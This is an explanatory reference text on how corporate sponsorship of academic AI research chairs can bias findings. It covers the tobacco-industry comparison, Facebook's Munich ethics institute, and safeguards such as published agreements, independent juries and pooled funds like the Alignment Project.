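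Company money could also change a field without changing any researcher's views, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial selection. Suppose one honest researcher judges detectors by their average error and another by their worst-case error. If manufacturers sponsor only the first, her students get more posts and her papers get more readers, and ten years later most of the field may report averages. This could plausibly happen with chairs, since a sponsor can choose which team to approach, but the argument isn't based on any count of chairs or their former students.

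Some researchers leave universities altogether. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier work that found a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions had moved to industry. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes a wider shift of talent, data and computing power to private laboratories.

Sponsors of chairs openly hope to recruit. A doctoral student who wants a job at the sponsor may hesitate to embarrass it, so her career prospects could also affect her results. But some students stay in academia after working on a sponsor's problem, as Messoudi did at Compiègne.

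### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which first circulated in 2020, is the best-known attack on technology companies' funding of academics. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists. The data predate ChatGPT and the investment that followed, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up every tenure-track research professor of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They used websites and CVs to record whether each had received an award or grant from one of 14 technology companies. They then added professors who had worked for one of these companies, even as an intern, or had received money from one for their graduate studies.

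| Group | Professors | Direct funding, among those with known sources | Any financial tie, among those with known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics researchers because information online didn't show clearly whether they had ties. If none of the 16 had a tie, the true share would be 65%. Because of missing data, the share of all the computer scientists with direct funding could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected in the world, so the results are weak evidence about Bordeaux or Compiègne.

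From 1954 the tobacco industry paid for research through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which boasted in 1986 of having spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to subjects unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people choosing projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and favoured research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

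Abdalla and Abdalla list several objections to their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. Most people think technology companies, unlike cigarette makers, have done more good than harm. The harm from an algorithm is harder to identify than a death from lung cancer, and the company that makes a tool is often not the one that misuses it. Researchers may also have to deal with a technology company to study its products, because it controls access to them. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release internal documents that proved their intentions. Abdalla and Abdalla have no similar documents from technology companies, so they do not claim that these companies set out to distort research. They say they chose tobacco partly because readers' dislike of it would make them look more critically at technology funding, which makes the comparison less reliable as evidence.

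In 2025, Casper and colleagues revived the comparison more narrowly, likening recent calls for more evidence before regulating AI to similar calls in the debates over tobacco and climate change. The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it does not show whether the evidence is too weak to justify regulation.

The comparison with tobacco companies is even weaker for industrial chairs. A cigarette maker could not make its product safe and had a strong reason to hide that. An aircraft maker loses heavily if its software causes a crash, so it usually wants to hear about a fault before the aircraft flies. A bank wants to know whether its model misjudges borrowers. The sponsor's interest differs from the public's when someone else bears the harm, as when a bank wrongly turns down a loan applicant.

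A company that sponsors a chair could still use one tobacco industry tactic, which is to pay for good research that draws attention away from its product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that social media companies have shifted blame from the design of their platforms by supporting many studies of users' behaviour. An equivalent for factories would be a study of why operators trust a faulty detector too much. The subject is valuable and a sponsor may well neglect it, but a sponsor with a bad detector might also be happy to fund the study if it concluded that the operators needed more training.

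There is also a documented case of a tobacco sponsor retaliating against a university faculty. After law students at the University of Toronto helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor, Imperial Tobacco withdrew its usual funding from the law faculty's annual conference.

### Why chairs are harder to study than drug trials

Researchers could measure the effects of sponsorship in medicine because, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, most trial reports declare who paid, and trials in one area are often similar enough to combine. Each trial also tests whether a treatment works, so a reviewer can classify the result as favourable or unfavourable.

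Papers from chairs on safe AI vary widely. One proves a theorem, another tests a detector on public images, and a third proposes a way for software agents to explain their actions. For many, no result would be good or bad for the sponsor. A single paper may also acknowledge support from a company, a foundation, the CNRS and the ANR, and the thesis behind it may have another funder.

The tests are the most promising place to start. A reviewer could take papers that evaluate a working system, record whether each tested it in poor light, on rare parts or on data from a second site, and compare papers from sponsored chairs with those from similar laboratories without sponsors. The comparison laboratories would need the same kind of access to industrial data, otherwise the study would mostly measure differences in that access.

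Suppose 60% of independent evaluations of AI systems favoured the system and 76% of sponsored ones did, a difference the size of the one Cochrane found for drugs. A study would need about 130 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 0.05 significance level. A chair with six doctoral students who each publish three papers produces 18, and only some of those evaluate a working system. Even if all of them did, filling the sponsored group would take the full output of seven or eight such chairs. The table at the start of this reference lists six, one of which has no holder yet.

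## How independent a chair can be, and which safeguards help

Researchers are independent if they can choose their subjects and methods, interpret their results and decide how to publish them on scientific grounds alone. *Indépendance de la recherche et de l'expertise dans les contextes de relations* (Desquilbet, Cortinas Muñoz et al., 2024) sets out this standard for a French national commission on ethics in public health and the environment.

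An industry-funded chair is usually only partly independent. The researchers choose their own methods, but they share the choice of subject with a sponsor, and their right to publish depends on an agreement that outsiders seldom see. How much these limits matter depends largely on which results would hurt the sponsor.

### What each kind of sponsor wants to hear

The table groups sponsors by how they earn their money. The findings are inferences from these financial interests and do not describe how any of the companies has treated researchers.

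| Sponsor | Examples | A finding it would welcome | A finding it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI and bears its failures | Airbus, Crédit Agricole | a detector it has not yet installed misses cracks in low light | a system already in service has made errors for years |
| Sells AI services or certification | Sopra Steria, ALTEN, Lloyd's Register | clients need a new kind of test | a free tool works just as well |
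| Develops the models under study | Google, OpenAI, Facebook | a training method that makes a model invent fewer facts | a serious fault that nobody can fix before the next release |

If a chair finds a weakness in an AI system before a manufacturer installs it, the manufacturer can buy better lamps or choose another supplier. After three years in service, the same finding may force a recall and give injured customers evidence for a lawsuit. The manufacturer still needs to know about the weakness, but it has a new reason to keep the finding private.

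A company that sells services loses most from a result showing that customers don't need them. If the chair at CentraleSupélec found that a factory runs as well on a fixed timetable as it does under a group of AI agents, manufacturers would save money and ALTEN would have less to sell.

An AI developer has the most to lose from a chair's research, because one paper about one model could affect the developer's whole business. A car maker that learns of a faulty detector can switch to another, but a developer's model is its main product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that evidence of harm can lead to regulation that reduces or ends an industry's profits.

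Some companies belong in more than one row. Airbus uses AI in its aircraft, and its subsidiary Airbus Protect sells tools for complying with regulations. Readers may learn more about a chair's likely bias from which department pays for it than from the company's name.

### The case for chairs

Companies hold records of failures that a university could not collect by itself. Suppose a casting fault occurs once in 10,000 parts. An engineer who wants 99 examples to calibrate a detector has to inspect about 990,000 parts. A plant that makes 5,000 a day produces that many in 198 working days, but a laboratory that buys castings for its experiments would never buy that many.

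Critics of company money also see benefits in working with industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want to separate companies and universities completely, because joint work gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps bring their ideas into products. In *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, Kirkham (2022) calls for much stricter limits on industry's influence but agrees that companies pay for research that would not otherwise exist and that some studies are impossible without them.

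Researchers also need to test their methods in industry. They cannot learn from a public set of driving images how well a detector works with a dirty lens on a night shift, or whether the operator has learned to ignore its alarms. A team that visits the plant may find that the problem it planned to solve hardly matters and that another one stops production every week.

The best argument concerns the sponsor's own interest. Suppose a manufacturer makes a million parts a year, 1% of them cracked, and each cracked part that reaches a customer costs it €500:

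- if the detector misses 1% of cracks, 100 bad parts get through and cost €50,000 a year
- if it misses 8%, 800 get through and cost €400,000

The manufacturer has a strong reason to pay for an honest answer. If a chair reported 1% when the true figure was 8%, the manufacturer would face €350,000 a year in unexpected costs, about twice the yearly budget of the chair at Compiègne. It would also discover the error, because its customers would send the parts back.

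Without a chair, the company would often do the research itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies' researchers work with little outside scrutiny and no duty to share what they find. A doctoral student must at least defend a thesis before academics from other institutions. Even a chair with some publication restrictions can therefore make more knowledge public than the company would have.

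### The case against

A sponsor can protect its interests without interfering in any study. Desquilbet and colleagues note that private funders can influence what researchers learn by not paying for work that might go against their interests. In a chair, the academic and the company usually agree on the subject before the company pays. At that stage they can leave out a question that is awkward for the company without breaking a contract or suppressing a manuscript.

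A chair's renewal can depend on the sponsor's goodwill. The pressure also reaches beyond the chair holder and can make young researchers careful even when nobody threatens them. Kirkham describes how companies can affect a whole career in computer science. Universities count grant income when they judge academics. Doctoral students take internships at companies and often work there later, and company employees sit on the committees that accept or reject conference papers.

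Kirkham offers arguments and examples, not measurements, and he mostly has Google, Microsoft and Facebook in mind. A tyre maker has far less influence over AI conferences than Google does, but his point about doctoral students applies to almost any sponsor that hires engineers.

Researchers who depend on a sponsor's data may also be unable to tell when the data are wrong. Under the Social Science One programme, Facebook agreed to share data with academics. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, researchers waited almost two years for it. After several papers had been published, they learned that the data set omitted nearly half of the users whose political preferences the company had identified. Nothing suggests that Facebook did this on purpose, but the academics had no other source to check against. Similarly, if a factory's database leaves out the night shift, a chair will publish an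 error rate for the day shift, believing that it covers the whole plant.

A later project, on the American election of 2020, gave Facebook's parent company Meta more control. Every experimental design needed Meta's approval, which led the project's independent observer to call the arrangement "independence by permission". During the study period, Meta also ran 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content on the platform. One of the project's papers did not mention these measures, so its reviewers could not take them into account.

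A negative result about the sponsor's own system is the hardest to publish, because the sponsor may classify the error rate as confidential. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which Facebook reported that one of its measures against hate speech had failed, although they expect it has tried several. This concerns research by Facebook's employees, so it is only a partial guide to what a chair would publish.

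On balance, the case for a chair is convincing when a manufacturer wants to test a system before relying on it, but much weaker when a developer pays for research into the harm its own products may do.

### Facebook's gift to Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. DW's *Facebook funds AI ethics center in Munich* (2019) converts this to €6.6 million, while the university puts it at €6.5 million. Although it was an institute, it resembled a chair in that the announcement named its director, Christoph Lütge, who already held an endowed chair in business ethics at the university.

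Facebook's terms for the TUM institute sounded generous but slightly ambiguous. Quiñonero Candela (2019), then a director of machine learning at Facebook, repeatedly calls the institute independent in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*. But he also says that the company would "help offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals" to make them more useful in practice. A company that comments on proposals can influence them even if researchers are free to ignore its comments.

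Lütge described the terms differently. He told Times Higher Education (*Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*, 2019) that written statements left the institute "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked, and that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, he called the money a gift with no obligations.

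The critics worried more about what Facebook gained from the announcement than about individual studies. The company was then trying to recover from several data scandals. In *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, the digital rights site Netzpolitik.org called the gift successful marketing. Virginia Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies try to avoid regulation by claiming to act ethically, but she said she did not know enough about the institute to judge it. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher in Paris, welcomed company money for ethics research but said it should not count as absolution.

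Lütge accepted that Facebook's reputation might benefit, which he thought was fine if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer. He warned that Facebook could not just pay and then ignore the findings. He also argued that the institute would be under less pressure to please Facebook because the money would fund temporary doctoral and postdoctoral posts, not permanent professors. This argument is only partly convincing. The university would have no permanent salaries to cover when the money ran out, but a postdoctoral researcher whose contract was ending would still need someone to fund the next one.

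Members of two parliaments questioned their governments about the gift. In February 2019 the German federal government replied that it had no information about the agreement and that protecting academic freedom was the university's job (Deutscher Bundestag, *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*, 2019). In July Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government for the agreement's exact wording. The science ministry replied that it did not have the text (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). It nevertheless stated, based on what the university had told it, that Facebook could have no influence on the institute.

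Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University of Applied Sciences, later cast doubt on that assurance. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the university needed Facebook's written approval to appoint a different director. If he is right, Facebook could veto a replacement for the director who chose the research, though it could not choose the research itself. Toronto's rules for named chairs forbid such a veto.

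The institute opened later in 2019 and is now part of the university's School of Social Sciences and Technology. It said the gift came with no conditions or expectations, according to Computable, a Dutch-language technology magazine. None of these documents shows Facebook changing or blocking a study. But the university was wrong to ask the public and its own ministry to trust a contract that neither could read.

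### Published agreements

The simplest safeguard is to publish the agreement, as Osgyan's question suggests. If the university in Munich had done so at the start, anyone could have checked the clause on the director in a few minutes. The Collège de France comes close by giving copies of its patronage agreements to people who ask.

A university should find it easier to publish a gift agreement than a research contract, because a patron gets no rights over the results and there should be few commercial terms to hide. Publishing the agreement also helps the researchers, who can point to it if the company later objects to a paper.

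Publishing a chair's funding agreement cannot reveal a conversation over lunch or a proposal that the chair holder decided not to write. Companies may also move sensitive terms into a separate data agreement, so a university would need to publish that too, or at least the part that defines what is confidential.

### Several sponsors

Quiñonero Candela said the Munich institute would look for other funders, and Lütge confirmed it. More sponsors make it easier for a laboratory to lose one. Take a chair with €200,000 a year:

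| Sponsors | Largest contribution | What remains if the largest sponsor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One | €200,000 | nothing |
| Five, with equal shares | €40,000 | €160,000 |
| Five, one of which pays most | €160,000 | €40,000 |

If the sponsors contribute equal shares, a chair that loses one would have to give up roughly one doctoral student. In the last row, the chair has just as many sponsors but still depends on one company. The Bordeaux chair lists its first five sponsors without saying how much each pays, so an outsider cannot tell which row it resembles.

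Sponsors may also share an interest. Five banks would probably all dislike a study showing that automated lending denies loans to people who would have repaid them. A better mix would include an organisation that pays for the harm or represents the people who suffer it, such as an insurer or a consumer association. Consumer associations rarely have €40,000 a year to spare, so the university might have to offer one a seat on the steering committee without asking for money.

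### A selection jury without sponsors

Kirkham wants reviewers with no ties to the company to choose which projects its money supports. Reviewers and applicants would not know each other's names. The Toulouse cluster used an independent international jury to choose its chairs, though companies had met the candidates beforehand.

Hiding applicants' names from reviewers works poorly in a small field. Most qualified reviewers would know who wrote a French proposal on certifying neural networks for aircraft, with experiments on particular aviation hardware. A jury can also choose only among the proposals it receives, so if the call is for better crack detectors, no jury will select a study of the people who use them.

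Kirkham argues that companies should fund organisations instead of named researchers, because the prestige of a grant from a famous company helps the individual researcher's career. An industrial chair is built around a named academic, so this rule would abolish French chairs in their present form. A university could partly follow it by accepting money for a theme and then letting a jury choose the holder, as Toronto does with its own selection committee.

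He also proposes bringing companies in after the award. A public agency would choose the projects on merit, and a panel of companies would then divide the winning projects among themselves by best fit. This saves time because losing applicants never need a partner. The risk is that no company on the panel has the right data or enough interest to send an engineer. For a chair on safe AI, that would remove much of the reason for involving a company.

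### An unconditional right to publish

The standard in Desquilbet and colleagues includes researchers' freedom to make their results public where and when they choose. The Collège de France's charter gives its researchers this freedom in their dealings with patrons. Lütge's public assurances dealt mainly with how the institute could spend Facebook's money, which is a separate matter because a team may be free to study whatever it likes and still need permission to report its findings.

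This is probably the most valuable protection for a chair that tests its sponsor's systems. For it to work, the agreement should list what the company can keep secret, such as customers' names and technical drawings, and state that the company cannot keep error rates or test conditions secret.

A fixed delay in publication is sometimes reasonable. If a team finds a way to make a power station's monitoring system miss an attack, the operator needs time to fix the weakness before it becomes public. The agreement should set a date after which the team can publish even if the repair is unfinished.

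The right to publish does not help when a research question is never studied. A chair holder who hopes for a renewal may also choose not to use that right, and no contract clause can prevent this.

### A levy on company money

Kirkham proposes that universities charge a heavy overhead on company grants and spend it on other academics' research that has no connection to industry. He also wants universities to stop matching company money and to stop counting it when they judge an academic's performance.

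A 15% levy on a €1 million chair would raise €150,000. At about €42,000 per person per year, the figure in the Compiègne plan, that would pay for one three-year doctorate with a little left over. The student could study whether operators stop checking parts once they trust a detector, a subject a manufacturer may never offer to fund.

The levy has practical problems. A company might give less, or take its money to a university that has no levy. ANR limits permanent staff and overheads together to 25% of a chair's budget, so a large levy might not fit within that limit. If the university managers who court sponsors also choose which projects the levy funds, they may avoid subjects that would offend those sponsors.

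The student would also have trouble getting data, since the manufacturer has no reason to let her into the plant. Kirkham proposes a right of access, similar to citizens' right to request documents from a public authority. An independent body would decide which qualified academics can study a large technology company's systems. This would need new legislation, and until then he wants conferences and journals to refuse papers based on data that other academics could not obtain on fair terms. That rule would exclude many of the most useful papers from industrial chairs, because a manufacturer that shares its castings with one laboratory will seldom share them with all.

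### Disclosure by authors

Journals already ask authors to declare who paid them, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that this works in technology research. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who have received its funding or fellowships. A search of OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's money. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since some recipients may have published nothing relevant and others several papers, but the gap is large enough to justify a closer look. In several papers, the authors named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests.

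One proposal is for journals to ask authors and reviewers about their ties several times during publication and to keep a shared database of the answers. The proposal also mentions mandatory retraction when authors fail to disclose a tie. That seems too harsh for an honest omission in a sound paper, where a prominent correction would give readers the same information.

French experience in health and environmental research suggests that disclosure rules are not enough. Desquilbet and colleagues report that public bodies in these fields have tightened their procedures for declaring interests over recent decades, but they judge the tools still inadequate and too narrow, with weaknesses in the checks and penalties. Rules on second jobs are also hard to enforce, because people find ways around them.

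Desquilbet and colleagues cite a broad legal definition of conflict of interest. For French public servants, it covers any situation that could influence the impartial performance of their duties, or appear to. If a ministry asked a CNRS researcher to assess a product from the software company her chair depends on, she would probably have a conflict of interest, even if she judged the product fairly. She could declare the tie or leave the assessment to someone else. But Desquilbet and colleagues also note that experts without ties can be hard to find. A working group on aviation standards that excluded everyone who had worked with Airbus would lose many of the people who understand the subject.

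Every chair should disclose its industry funding in each paper, which takes little effort. Disclosure shows readers where to look for bias, but not how much there is.

### Pooled funds and the Alignment Project

A pooled fund separates each company from the researchers it pays for. Several funders put money into one pot, and the fund's managers choose the projects. The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, works roughly this way. The institute puts the fund at more than £27 million and lists its backers as including public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, charities, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

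OpenAI joined in February 2026, giving $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That was about £5.6 million, or a fifth of the fund. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer the grant. OpenAI says its money allowed the fund to support more projects that experts had already reviewed, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one.

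The dates support this account. The timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* has applications closing on 10 September 2025 and funding decisions by 19 November:

1. Researchers sent in a short outline, which the institute checked against five published criteria, including relevance, feasibility and originality.
2. Those on the shortlist had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from an adviser assigned by the fund.
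3. A panel that did not include those advisers assessed the full proposals.

OpenAI announced its grant about three months after the planned decisions, so the grant could hardly have influenced what the first applicants proposed. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the £27 million backs about 60 projects. If the projects received all of it, they would get an average of £450,000 each, and OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of them.

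However, the fund's rules give funders more power than OpenAI's description suggests. Each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and funders other than the British government may attach different terms to their grants. Nothing shows that OpenAI scored any applications, and the rules were written before it joined. But the rules would let a company favour certain projects. A stricter fund would remove that option and use one agreement, with the same publication rights, for every grant.

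Later rounds may also be harder to keep separate from OpenAI's interests. According to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*, a second round was due to open in summer 2026. Applicants would have known who was paying, and some might have tailored their proposals to suit the funders. The fund is also limited to alignment and the control of AI systems, so a study of how chatbots affect teenagers would probably not qualify, even if the public wanted one.

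Even so, the shared fund protects researchers far better than a chair with a single sponsor. If OpenAI disliked a paper and stopped giving, the fund would lose a fifth of its money, but the researcher might lose nothing. The fund also has public and charitable backers, which don't sell AI models.

Industrial chairs could borrow the idea, but they would find it harder to get access to factories. A mathematician working on alignment may need only a salary and computing time, whereas a team that studies cracked castings also needs the castings. A company that pays into a general fund has less reason to open its factory to a particular team. One solution would be for a pool of manufacturers to pay the salaries while individual companies supply data under separate, published agreements. A company that disliked a result could then stop supplying data, but the team's doctoral student would still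 have a job and could look for another factory.
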